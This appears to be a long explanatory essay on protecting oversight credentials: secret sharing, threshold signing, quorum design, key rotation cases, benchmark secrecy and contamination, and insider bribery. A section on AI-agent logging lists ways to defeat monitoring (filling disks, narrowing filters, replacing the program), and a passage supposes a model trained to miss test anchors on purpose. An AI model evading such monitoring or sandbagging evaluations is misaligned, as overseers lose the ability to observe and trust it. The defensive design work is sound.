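In 1979 Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret, such as a key, into shares so that any *t* shares are enough to recover it and *t* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. This avoids two problems with cutting a key into pieces. If three people each hold four digits of a 12-digit code, two of them together have only 10,000 combinations left to try, and if any one of them loses his digits, the others have to guess.

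For a quorum of two, the method uses a straight line, because it takes two points to determine one. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer, the person or machine that creates the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The dealer calculates modulo 11, dividing each result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. The first custodian's share is the point (1, 10). The second's is (2, 2), because 7 + 3 × 2 = 13 leaves a remainder of 2, and the third's is (3, 5), because 7 + 3 × 3 = 16 leaves 5.

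Suppose the first two custodians want to recover the secret. Between their points, *x* rises by 1 and the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and going back one step from the first point gives *f*(0) = 10 − 3 = 7. The first and third custodians get the same answer. Their values differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3.

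The first custodian alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. Every possible secret fits.

| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that would give the share (1, 10) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Because the dealer chose the slope at random from these 11 numbers, the custodian has no reason to think any secret more likely than another, and a faster computer would not help him. If the scheme used ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, the third custodian's share would be 16, and he could narrow the secret down to 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 or 16 if he knew that the slope was a whole number and the secret was not negative.

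For a quorum of three, the dealer uses a curve with two random coefficients instead of a line with one, and each additional member of the quorum adds another coefficient. Real systems replace 11 with a prime dozens of digits long, because anyone could guess a secret between 0 and 10.

This method's weakness is that the full key exists on both the computer that creates the shares and the computer that combines them. Anyone who controls either one can copy the key and use it without the custodians. IANA's staff split and reassemble the storage key with HSMs for this reason, but an evaluator that uses an ordinary laptop has to trust whoever set it up.

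A dishonest custodian can also give a false share. In the example, the secret equals twice the first share minus the second. If the second custodian gives 3 instead of 2, the result is 20 − 3 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The first custodian has the wrong secret, while the second, who knows how far off his share was, can work out the right one. A third share would expose the lie, because (1, 10), (2, 3) and (3, 5) do not lie on one line.

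### Signing without rebuilding the key

With threshold signing, the custodians use their shares separately and never put the key back together. Each custodian calculates part of a signature on their own device, and anyone can combine the parts into a full signature. FROST, published in 2024 as the internet specification RFC 9591, does this for Schnorr signatures, a common type.

A Schnorr signature contains a number *z* = *k* + *cs*, where *s* is the secret key, *k* is a fresh random number that hides it, and *c* is a number that depends on the message. Custodians can each calculate part of this sum. In the example above, *s* is twice the first share minus the second. Suppose *c* is 4 and the two custodians choose 5 and 9 as their random numbers. The first custodian, whose share is 10, calculates 5 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 85, which is 8 modulo 11. The second, whose share is 2, calculates 9 − 4 × 2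 = 1. Adding the two results gives *z* = 9.

Someone with the whole key, 7, would get the same result. The random numbers add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, and 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 leaves 9. But neither custodian ever calculated the key. In FROST itself, each custodian uses two random numbers and first sends the others public values derived from them. This prevents a known way of forging signatures when several signings run at once.

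If a dealer created the key and handed out the shares, the dealer had the whole key at least once. The custodians can avoid this with a longer procedure in which they generate their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists. They still have to trust the software that shows them what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign each transfer. The thieves had altered the web page the signers used to check the transfer, so the signers approved something other than what they saw. Requiring more signatures would have made little difference if every signer had used the same page.

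A FROST signature looks the same as one made with a single key, so it doesn't reveal which custodians took part. If someone may have to investigate an approval later, three ordinary signatures from three people can be more useful, although every program that checks the approval then needs all the custodians' public keys.

### Two approvals in software

Many organisations use neither method. Instead, a program releases the model or changes the setting once two people have clicked "approve". This is cheap and familiar, and it stops an employee who has only an ordinary account. But the program's server has the access needed to act, and whoever administers it can change the rule, create a second account or reset an approver's password.

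If each person has the same illustrative 2% yearly risk of being compromised and any two of five approvers can act, the chance that at least two are compromised in a year is 0.38%. Adding one administrator who can bypass them raises the risk to about 2.4%. To guard against this, the organisation can require the same two approvals for any change to the rule, the program or the list of approvers. It also has to count people rather than accounts, because an engineer with both an everyday account and an administrator account could otherwise approve his own request.

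| Design | Where the whole key exists | Who could still defeat it alone |
|---|---|---|
| HSM with a quorum | Inside the device | The device's maker; anyone who controls emergency access |
| Split key | On the machine that splits it and wherever custodians rebuild it | Whoever controls either machine |
| Threshold signing | Nowhere, if custodians generate their shares jointly | Whoever controls the software they all use |
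| Two approvals in software | On the server that acts on the approvals | Whoever administers the server |

An HSM with a quorum is probably the most practical choice for a key that approves the release of model weights, since organisations have used such devices for decades. Threshold signing makes more sense if the custodians work for different organisations and none of them wants to keep the device. Software approvals are adequate for decisions that someone can reverse within a day.

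### Choosing the quorum

Raising *t*, the number of custodians needed to use a key, makes the key harder to misuse but easier to lose access to. Suppose each of five custodians independently has a 2% chance of being compromised. If each holds a full copy of the key, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, at least three have to be compromised. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², and adding the much smaller chances of four and five gives 0.008%.

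Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of being unavailable on the day the organisation needs the key, because of illness, travel or a lost card. If all five must take part, the chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A 3-of-5 quorum fails only if three or more are unavailable, a 0.12% chance. The table applies the same illustrative figures to other quorums, including IANA's.

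| Quorum | Enough custodians compromised within a year | Too few custodians available on the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (full copies) | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 7 (IANA, signing) | 0.026% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 7 (IANA, recovering the storage key) | 0.0000065% | 0.38% |

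IANA's two quorums suit their purposes. Officers have to meet four times a year, so IANA requires only three of them each time. Recovery is rare and briefly reassembles a whole key, so it is reasonable to require more people, even though this makes delay more likely.

The right choice depends on how much damage each kind of failure would do. Moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 cuts the chance of misuse by about 0.0077 percentage points and raises the chance of a lockout by about 2.1 points. If the organisation needs the key once a year, the change is worthwhile only if misuse would do at least roughly 280 times as much damage as a lockout. Misuse might be that much worse for a key that can export a frontier model's weights, since nobody can take the weights back and a lockout may only delay the export until a sick custodian recovers. It probably would not be for the only key to an evaluator's test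 set, because the evaluator would have to write a new test if enough shares were lost permanently.

All these figures apply only if a thief has to reach enough custodians within the year. If the organisation never refreshes the shares, the thief has much longer to do so.

### Three trustees and one lost key

The cryptographers' association IACR used the 3-of-3 quorum in the table for its 2025 election and had to void the result after a trustee lost his key. Its system let anyone see whose part of the decryption was missing. heise online's *WTF* observed that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

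The trustee resigned, and the association scheduled a new vote from 21 November to 20 December. It also promised a 2-of-3 quorum and a written procedure for trustees. As a reader commenting at Schneier on Security pointed out, two trustees could now collude. On the illustrative figures, the change makes misuse about 150 times as likely but cuts the chance of a lockout from 14.3% to 0.73%.

Another reader suggested five trustees and a quorum of three. This would keep the rule that no two trustees can collude and reduce the chance of a lockout to 0.12%, but it would require finding two more trustees. Requiring the trustees to decrypt a dummy ballot during the last week of voting might also have revealed that a key was missing before the count, though with a 3-of-3 quorum they would still have had to start again.

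### When custodians fail together

The calculation so far assumes that the custodians are compromised independently. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that a single event compromises all five, such as an order from their common manager or a flaw in the software they all use. The total risk for a 3-of-5 quorum is then about 0.508%, and almost all of it comes from the common event.

Adding custodians barely helps if the same event could capture all of them. A 4-of-7 quorum would reduce the independent part of the risk from 0.008% to 0.0005%, but the total would fall only to about 0.501%. Halving the chance of that event, perhaps by choosing custodians who report to different managers, would reduce the total for five custodians to about 0.26%. An organisation should therefore make its custodians more independent before it appoints more of them.

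The theft from the cryptocurrency network Ronin in March 2022 shows how a quorum can become much weaker than it looks. Ronin moved money for players of the online game Axie Infinity, and five of nine keys had to sign each withdrawal. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four keys, one short of the quorum. In November 2021, a separate body named Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign with a fifth key while the company was struggling with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

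Attackers who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could use five keys. They took about $600 million in cryptocurrency, and Ronin's operators noticed only six days later, after a user could not withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to hackers working for North Korea.

If all nine keys had been independent, each with a 2% annual chance of compromise, the chance of losing five in a year would have been less than one in two million. If a compromise of Sky Mavis exposed all four of its keys, the chance was about 0.19%, because the attackers needed the company and any one of the other five keys. The forgotten permission raised it to 2%, the same as if one company had held the only key. Listing who could sign with each key, rather than who owned it, would have revealed this.

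After the theft, Ronin raised its quorum from five of nine keys to eight of nine. This made theft harder, but if each key had a 5% chance of being unavailable, the operators would be locked out 7.1% of the time. It also let anyone with two keys block every withdrawal. In general, when *t* of *n* keys are required, one organisation should control fewer than *t*, so that it cannot act alone, and no more than *n* − *t*, so that it cannot stop the others from acting. Sky Mavis's four keys met both conditions before it gained permission to use a fifth, which suggests that an organisation should stay well below these limits. With five custodians, it is simplest to let no employer or manager control more than one.

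Custodians can also become unavailable together. On the illustrative figures, IANA has less than one chance in 100,000 of failing to find three officers. But according to NOG.FI's timeline, preparations for a new root key stalled in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling. Appointing more officers would not have helped, since they could not have travelled either. In April 2020 IANA added a plan for producing signatures further ahead than usual if it expects people or buildings to be unavailable for a long time.

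### An account that can switch off monitoring

In the first example, anyone on the developer's monitoring team should be able to turn on logging of its AI agents or make it record more, but turning it off or making it record less should require a 3-of-5 quorum. If the developer instead put the monitoring engineer's whole account under the quorum, it would also need three people to turn logging back on.

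The five custodians might come from the monitoring team, the security team, the legal department, the team that runs the agents and an outside evaluator. No two should report to the same manager. If any one of them can switch logging on, the chance that all five are unavailable is about three in ten million. The chance that three are compromised is 0.008%, plus any remaining chance that a single event compromises all five.

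Each custodian should approve a specific request that names the agents and states the reason, start time and end time. The logging program checks the signatures and switches itself back on at the end time, just as IANA's signatures expire after 21 days. It should also refuse to accept the same approval twice, so that an approval for two hours on Sunday morning can't be reused on Monday. Under these rules, the man who threatens the engineer's daughter could not switch off logging with the engineer's account alone.

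The engineer could still try to stop the logging without using the switch. He could fill the disk, disconnect the server or narrow a filter until the program recorded almost nothing. If he could replace the program, he could also remove its signature check, so changes to the program need the same quorum. The agents should also stop automatically if their records stop arriving. Disconnecting the server would then halt the agents, which is disruptive but keeps them from acting unrecorded.

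The records should go immediately to a store run by keepers outside the quorum. The keepers can read the records but have no power over the logging, and the custodians can add records but not edit or delete them. If each record carries a number and a hash of the one before, the keepers can detect a missing or altered record. This separation would have made it harder for Nickolas Sharp to tamper with his employer's logs. If the quorum's total risk is 0.508% and one independent keeper has a 2% chance of compromise, the chance that both fail in the same year is about 0.01%. The keeper cannot prevent a captured quorum from switching off logging, but can report it.

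Engineers sometimes have a good reason to turn logging off, such as when it is slowing down every server or recording customers' passwords. If this happens at night, waking three custodians to approve the change could take an hour, and engineers will ask for a quicker option. The company can let any member of the team pause the agents instead. Pausing them is safer than turning logging off with the quorum's approval, but it costs money, and the company has to accept that cost in advance if it doesn't want someone to build a way around the quorum.

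A coerced employee could also do real damage by repeatedly pausing agents that book patients' appointments or keep other services running. One person's pause could expire after an hour unless a quorum extends it. The same reasoning applies to other oversight credentials. For example, one person should be able to block a model's release or revoke an evaluator's access key, but approving a release or issuing a key should take several people.

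The custodians also need practice. A rehearsal every three months, using a test system and their real cards, would reveal a lost card or a custodian who has left the company. In one rehearsal, the organiser could also test whether custodians read what they approve by submitting a request with the wrong end date and counting how many of the five sign it.

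## Replacing keys and test items on a schedule and after a leak

Even a key with five careful custodians is more likely to have leaked after ten years than after one, because people leave, laptops go missing and old backups pile up. A test is also more likely to have leaked once an evaluator has run it on dozens of models. Organisations therefore replace keys and questions on a schedule as well as after a known leak. Replacing keys is routine work but easy to put off. New questions are expensive, and scores on them are hard to compare with scores on the old ones.

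### How long a key should last

NIST calls the length of time a key may be used its cryptoperiod. Its key management guidance, SP 800-57, recommends a maximum of about one to three years for a private signing key, after which the owner must destroy it. NIST lists staff turnover, the number of copies and where the key is used among the factors that should shorten or lengthen this period. It also notes that stealing a key is often easier than breaking the mathematics behind it, so how a key is protected usually matters more than its size. A 2025 draft revision by NIST adds a section on key storage and covers newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

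A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen key. If a theft is equally likely on any day and nobody notices it, the thief can use the key for half its lifetime on average. That is 18 months for a three-year key and 45 days for a 90-day key.

Replacing keys carries its own risks. NIST warns that where people distribute keys by hand, changing them more often might increase the risk of exposure. Suppose each manual change has a 1% chance of exposing the new key or locking everyone out. Monthly changes would then carry an 11.4% chance of at least one such failure each year, compared with 1% for a yearly change. A program can replace API keys every few weeks without much trouble, but a key that needs several custodians in a room should probably last a year or more.

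NIST distinguishes the period in which a key's owner may sign with it from the usually longer period in which others may check the signatures. A developer needs this distinction because it may have to confirm in December that an approval from March was genuine. But a program that still accepts the old public key will also accept a signature that a thief makes in December with the stolen private key and backdates to March. The developer can keep a list of the old approvals in a store that the signers cannot edit, and reject anything else signed with the old key.

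### When to replace a key early

According to NIST, a key's remaining lifetime no longer matters once someone has compromised it. Organisations often have to decide whether to replace a key without knowing if it has been compromised. A staff departure, a lost device or a suspected approach to a member of staff is usually reason enough to replace it.

When a monitoring engineer leaves, the organisation should change every password he knew and every key he could have copied. If he could use a key only through a hardware security module, closing his account is enough for that key. If a laptop is lost, the organisation should replace whatever was stored on it, even if the disk was encrypted, unless it is sure that the laptop was locked. If a custodian reports that a stranger offered her money, the organisation should replace her colleagues' credentials as well as hers, because the stranger may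 have approached them first.

Most of these replacements will prove unnecessary. If replacing a key costs $2,000 and misuse would cost $1 million, replacement is still worthwhile whenever the chance of compromise exceeds 0.2%. Replacing a key that thousands of machines have to recognise may cost hundreds of times more, so it is worth reducing that cost before a replacement is needed.

### Files copied before the change

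A new key protects only data encrypted with it. The Navy's daily cipher settings limited the damage from any one stolen list because each day's messages were new. A test set keeps the same questions, so anyone with the old key and a copy of the old files can still read them after the key changes.

Suppose an evaluator encrypts its test questions and changes the key every month. In March an employee copies the encrypted file and the key. In April the evaluator encrypts the same questions with a new key and deletes the old key, but the employee can still open her March copy. If she had taken only the key, she could open a backup from March with it. The evaluator should therefore destroy its old copies or re-encrypt them whenever it changes the key, though it cannot do this to copies someone has already taken.

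Changing keys every month helps protect material that keeps growing, such as the activity logs of AI agents, because someone who steals the March key can read March's logs but not April's.

### The Microsoft key from 2016

In May and June 2023, attackers used a signing key that Microsoft had created seven years earlier to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, investigated the case in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators believe it has ties to the Chinese government.

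When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system gives their browser a token, a signed statement of who they are. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. With the stolen key, Storm-0558 could sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email service accept it too. Together, the key and the flaw let Storm-0558 open essentially any mailbox on that service.

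Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but, according to the Board, delayed this because of unforeseen difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems. Windows Report's *CSRB accuses Microsoft of neglecting its security systems* adds that Microsoft had been replacing these keys by hand, stopped in 2021 and did nothing about the old ones before the attack. It stopped after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Stopping avoided another such outage but left old keys in use for two more years.

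By 2023, Microsoft's old key was no longer supposed to be used to sign new tokens, but the mail servers still accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft could have found this out by signing a harmless test token with the old key and checking whether a server rejected it. An AI developer can run the same test on an old approval key each time it installs a new one.

Retiring the key on time might not have stopped the attack. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. One of the company's 46 hypotheses was that an insider had copied it during its creation. If the thief copied the key only once, before March 2021, retiring it on time would have made the copy useless. But a thief with continuing access to Microsoft's systems could have taken the next key as well, as John Walker photographed each new list.

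### The change of root key in October 2026

The internet's root key, KSK-2017, was even older when IANA replaced it. It signed the root zone from October 2018 to October 2026, far longer than NIST recommends. Unlike Microsoft, IANA always knew which key was in use and had a successor ready.

According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA published the new DNS root key, KSK-2024, on 11 January 2025, 21 months before its scheduled first use. Computers that check DNS signatures can automatically accept a new key after receiving it, signed with the current key, for 30 days. In July 2026, ICANN said that more than 95% of the systems reporting their status had accepted KSK-2024.

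ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's 15 October statement that it was assessing reports of affected systems. The old key remains valid for checking until 11 January 2027, when IANA plans to revoke it. Removing it from the root zone in March would complete a process of more than two years.

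The original plan was to change the key every three years. According to NOG.FI's timeline, noisy measurements delayed the first change from 2017 to 2018. The pandemic and ageing hardware later delayed the second. IANA now aims again to change the key every three years, with each new key on standby for about two years before use.

A standby key is especially useful after a theft. Normally the operator signs the new key with the old one, but a thief who has the old key could use it to sign a key of their own. If other computers already trust a standby key, IANA can switch to that instead. A developer could likewise add its next public approval key to its release software in advance. It should keep the standby private key in a different device with different custodians, or one theft could take both keys.

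### Renewing shares without changing the secret

Replacing a key is harder when many systems depend on it. In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues published proactive secret sharing, which builds on Shamir's scheme and lets custodians replace their shares without changing the key.

In the earlier example, the secret was 7, the line was 7 + 3*x* modulo 11, and the three custodians held the values 10, 2 and 5. To renew the shares, they add a second line that passes through zero, which leaves the secret, the value at *x* = 0, unchanged. Each custodian picks a random slope, say 1, 5 and 9. The slopes add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11, so the line they add is 4*x*. Nobody has to know the total, because each custodian sends each of the others only the value that the recipient needs to add.

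| Custodian | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7*x*, and the secret is still 7. Suppose a thief stole the first custodian's old share and now steals the second custodian's new one. The formula from before, twice the first share minus the second, gives 20 − 10 = 10 instead of 7. To recover the secret, the thief would need two shares from the same period. Real systems also include checks that catch a custodian who sends a false value or adds a line that changes the secret.

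With a quorum of three out of five, the benefit of renewing shares grows over time. Suppose each custodian has the usual illustrative 2% chance of compromise per year, independently of the others and from year to year. After ten years without renewal, the chance that a particular share has leaked is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, and the chance that at least three of the five have leaked is 4.6%. With yearly renewal, a thief must get at least three shares within the same year. The chance of that is 0.0078% per year, or about 0.08% over ten years, which is nearly 60 times lower than without renewal.

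This calculation assumes that each compromise is a single theft and that the stolen share is useless after the next renewal. But a custodian who has taken a bribe can hand over the new share too. If every compromised custodian stays compromised, the risk after ten years is 4.6% even with yearly renewal. Renewal works better when the organisation also replaces custodians periodically. It does not protect against a manager with authority over three custodians, who can order them all to hand over their shares in the same year.

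The custodians also have to destroy their old shares, including backups, since three old shares from the same year still reveal the key. Renewing shares is easy on connected devices but takes more work for people like IANA's volunteers, who keep theirs in bank deposit boxes. If someone has already copied the whole key, new shares don't help and the organisation needs a new key.

### Limiting how often a question is used

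No such method exists for test questions, because a reader remembers the question itself. An evaluator can only limit how many people and companies receive each question and stop using it after a while, as organisations that test people have done for decades.

Questions from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for admission to American graduate schools, became easier to leak when the test moved from paper to computer. Candidates sat the paper test on a few fixed dates. The computer version, introduced in 1993, was available on many more days, so the Educational Testing Service (ETS) repeatedly reused the same questions. In 1994 Kaplan, a company that coached candidates, sent about 20 employees to take the test and memorise questions. Kaplan gave ETS what they remembered and said it had wanted to expose the weakness. ETS briefly suspended the computer test, offered it less often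 afterwards, and sued Kaplan.

A simple model shows why a small group could do so much damage. Suppose each candidate gets 60 random questions from a pool of 500 and remembers half of them. Each candidate then has a 6% chance of remembering any particular question, so 20 candidates together recover 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71%, of the pool. With a pool of 5,000, they recover more questions in total but only 11% of the pool, so a later candidate who has studied the leaked questions would recognise about 7 of their 60 questions instead of 43.

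Testing an AI model through its developer's interface exposes questions much faster than testing people does. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare such tests with the SAT, an American college entrance test whose takers can remember only a limited amount. A developer can store every question it receives, so one run of all 500 questions gives it an exact copy, whereas Kaplan's employees had to reconstruct questions from memory.

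If the evaluator tests ten models a year through such interfaces and always sends all 500 questions, it sends each question outside the organization ten times. Sending a random 100 each time reduces that to about twice a year but makes the scores less precise. For a model that solves 40% of questions, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.2 with 500. With only 100 questions, two models a few points apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

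The evaluator should also record which developer received which question. A question sent to one developer's servers may still be new to another developer, provided nobody passed it on. With this record, the evaluator can avoid sending a developer the same question twice, although it will then have fewer common questions for comparing two of that developer's models.

### Retiring questions and keeping a reserve

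Retiring test questions on a schedule limits how long an undetected leak can mislead people, but it works more slowly than replacing a stolen key, which shuts out the thief at once. Suppose the evaluator replaces 100 of its 500 questions each year and the whole set leaks to one developer. After the first replacement, the developer would still have four-fifths of the questions in use. A model that can really solve 40% would score 100% at first, 88% after one year and 76% after two, and its score would fall to 40% only after five years.

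Like separate scores for each block, separate scores for the new questions can also reveal the leak. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) recounts that when researchers wrote a fresh set of questions to match GSM8k, a public test of school mathematics, the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13%. A lower score could also mean that the new questions are harder, so the evaluator needs to check their difficulty on other models.

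After a known leak, the evaluator cannot wait for the yearly replacements. It needs a reserve of finished questions that it has never sent to a developer, like the reserve set that MLCommons keeps for AILuminate. The reserve should have different authors and reviewers from the main test, because anyone who worked on both could have leaked both.

A reserve also needs testing before use, or the evaluator will discover any wrong answers or unexpected difficulty only when it needs the reserve. The evaluator can run public models on the questions using its own machines, with no outside connection, to estimate roughly how hard they are without giving them to a company. The estimate will be imperfect because different questions may be difficult for strong commercial models.

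Evaluators disagree about what to do with retired questions. NIST often keeps the images from its face recognition tests secret after an evaluation. Publishing them would let outsiders check the evaluation, but developers would train on them. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This helps outsiders judge the design, but they still cannot check whether the official answers are correct without seeing the questions.

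### A sealed exam for one occasion

Cruz and Aji propose to avoid long-term secrecy altogether. In their "LLM Olympiad", researchers submit difficult tasks and a small committee chooses among them. Participants know the rules, computing limits and required format in advance, but not the tasks or even their types. They commit to a fixed version of their model before they see the tasks. The organisers then run every model with the same software and publish the tasks, scoring program and results.

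Before the exam, the organisers encrypt the tasks and publish a hash of the encrypted file. When they release the file and its key, anyone can confirm that the organisers did not swap tasks after seeing the scores. The hash does not show whether a committee member sold the tasks before the exam. Cruz and Aji suggest conflict-of-interest rules for the committee and would normally bar task authors from submitting models to the same round.

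The main security benefit is that the tasks have to stay secret for only a short time. If 12 people can read them for one month instead of a year, the illustrative chance of a leak falls from 21.5% to about 2%. Preparation may take longer than a month, but the organisers can wait until near the end to give most readers access.

Freezing the models also prevents a company from trying many versions and reporting the best. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that one provider tested up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing one. The proposal allows a model to stay on its developer's servers if the developer commits to a version, but the rule is then hard to enforce because outsiders would have to trust that the version tested is the one promised.

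The format suits general ability better than dangerous abilities, since publishing detailed questions about biological weapons could cause harm. An annual exam would also miss many models, because developers release them throughout the year. Cruz and Aji present the exam as an addition to existing tests, which seems right.

### Putting old and new questions on one scale

Replacing every question in a test makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. If last year's model scored 50% on the old questions and this year's scores 50% on the new ones, the model may not have improved, or the new questions may be harder. Testing organisations solve this with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both sets.

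Suppose the old and new test sets share 100 anchor questions. The old model solved 50% of the anchors and 50% of the other old questions. The new model solves 75% of the anchors and 50% of the other new questions. Its odds on the anchors (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are 3 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 for the old model. A common assumption in test theory is that the ratio between two test-takers' odds stays the same across questions of the same kind. The new model would then also have odds of 3 to 1 on the other old questions, which is a score of 75%. Its score on the new questions doesn't show this improvement because those questions were harder.

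This makes the anchors the most valuable questions to steal. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one and the new questions are no harder, but the model's developer has obtained 20 of the 100 anchors. The model gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, so it scores 60% on the anchors and 50% on the new questions. The evaluator concludes that the new questions are harder and reports a score of 60% on the old scale, an error of ten points. If 20 questions had leaked from an ordinary test of 500, the score would have risen by only two points.

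Anchors are also the most exposed items, because they must stay in use after the evaluator retires the questions around them. More models receive them, and the staff who work on each new edition have to read them. The evaluator can replace the anchors gradually, using one group to link the first and second editions and another to link the second and third, but small errors then accumulate. If each link has an independent error of about two points, nine links have a combined error of about six.

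The evaluator should also compare the anchors with one another. If 20 of them suddenly become much easier while the other 80 do not, the evaluator can leave those 20 out of the calculation. This works less well if the developer has all the anchors or trains its model to miss some on purpose.

AI evaluators can compare the difficulty of old and new questions by giving both sets to several public models, run on the evaluators' own machines so that no developer sees the questions. If the models score 50% on the old set and 40% on the new one, the new set is harder. ETS did not have this option because, unlike a model, a person remembers the last test when taking a new one. Under the Olympiad proposal, organisers could use past entrants whose weights are public. The method becomes unreliable when the public models are so much weaker than the newest commercial ones that they solve almost none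 of the difficult questions.

### What a fresh private set cures

Replacing leaked questions removes only one source of misleading scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination by which precautions fail to prevent them, and keeping a test private prevents only the first type.

| Type | What the model has learned or found | What helps |
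|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question or its answer, including in paraphrase | Keep the question private |
| Derivative | The published material the author used | Use questions that combine several sources, and record where the material came from |
| Temporal | How something turned out after the author wrote the question | Ask about events still undecided when the model's training ended |
| Distributional | The usual pattern of such questions | Change names, numbers and irrelevant details, and compare the scores |
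| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the test, remove stray answers and read the transcripts |

If a private question is about a published medical case, a model can recall the case from its training without having seen the question. Writing another question about the same case would not help, but using unpublished results can avoid the problem. A new test set may therefore fix both this problem and the exposure of the old questions, if its writers choose their material carefully.

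The fourth type matters most when an evaluator is replacing leaked questions. If the original author writes the new ones by changing a few details of the old ones, a model trained on the leaked set may still have an advantage, as Singh's exposed models did on rebuilt tasks. Giving the work to someone who has not read the old questions is safer.

The fifth type depends on the run. Even new, perfectly secret questions offer no protection if the model can open a file containing the answers or find them online. Test developers also cannot promise that everyone will run their test carefully. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record their precautions with each score, and to write "unknown" where they cannot tell. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five types. The people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less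 reliable.

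## Preparing staff and institutions for bribery, coercion and capture

New questions and keys soon have people with access to them, and an attacker can target whoever among them is most likely to give in. How an organisation should prepare depends on the kind of pressure. An employee offered a bribe can usually refuse safely, so the employer mainly has to make the offer easy to report. An employee whose child is under threat needs protection first. If an improper order comes from the head of the organisation or from its government, someone outside that chain of command has to be able to refuse it.

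### How little access can cost

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' records. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the agents exposed no passwords, private keys or funds, but the criminals used the records to trick customers into sending them money. The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reported that Coinbase expected the breach to cost it $180 million to $400 million, although it affected less than 1% of monthly users.

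Customers have sued TaskUs, a contractor whose employees allegedly took the bribes. The customers allege that one employee received $200 for each photograph she took of an account. *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit* (Perera, 2026) reported in July that a judge had dismissed some of the claims.

C&M Software connects banks to Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. On 30 June 2025, thieves used a C&M IT employee's login to send fraudulent payment orders. São Paulo police said the employee admitted selling his access for R$5,000 and then entering commands for the thieves for another R$10,000, about $2,800 in total. One bank, BMP, lost R$541 million (roughly $100 million), and press estimates of the total theft ranged from R$800 million to R$1 billion.

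BMP's loss was about 36,000 times the bribe. An employer can't outbid someone who expects that kind of return, so it has to reduce what one person's access is worth. C&M could have required a second approval for unusual transfers. Coinbase had a harder problem, because support agents have to see customers' records to do their jobs, just as reviewers have to read test questions. Coinbase told customers that it had fired the people involved, was opening a support centre in the United States and was spending more on detecting insider threats. It has since disclosed that another contractor improperly opened the records of about 30 customers, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* (2026).

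### Getting people to report an approach

Suppose each person a stranger tries to bribe has a 30% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A stranger who approaches one person then goes unreported 70% of the time, while one who approaches three people goes unreported 34% of the time (0.7³).

The buyer can stop as soon as he has what he needs. Suppose 10% of people accept his offer, 30% report him and 60% refuse but say nothing. If he approaches the evaluator's 12 readers in turn, he has a 25% chance of finding a willing one before anyone reports him. If he needs three of five custodians, his chance of recruiting them before a report is about 0.5%. Raising the reporting rate to 60% would cut these figures to 14% and 0.24%. Better reporting is especially valuable for test questions, because a single willing reader can leak them.

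A careful buyer will do better than this because he won't choose people at random. He may know who is in debt, or recruit through a friend, as John Walker did. The employee at C&M told police that the man who first approached him, outside a bar, already knew what he did for a living.

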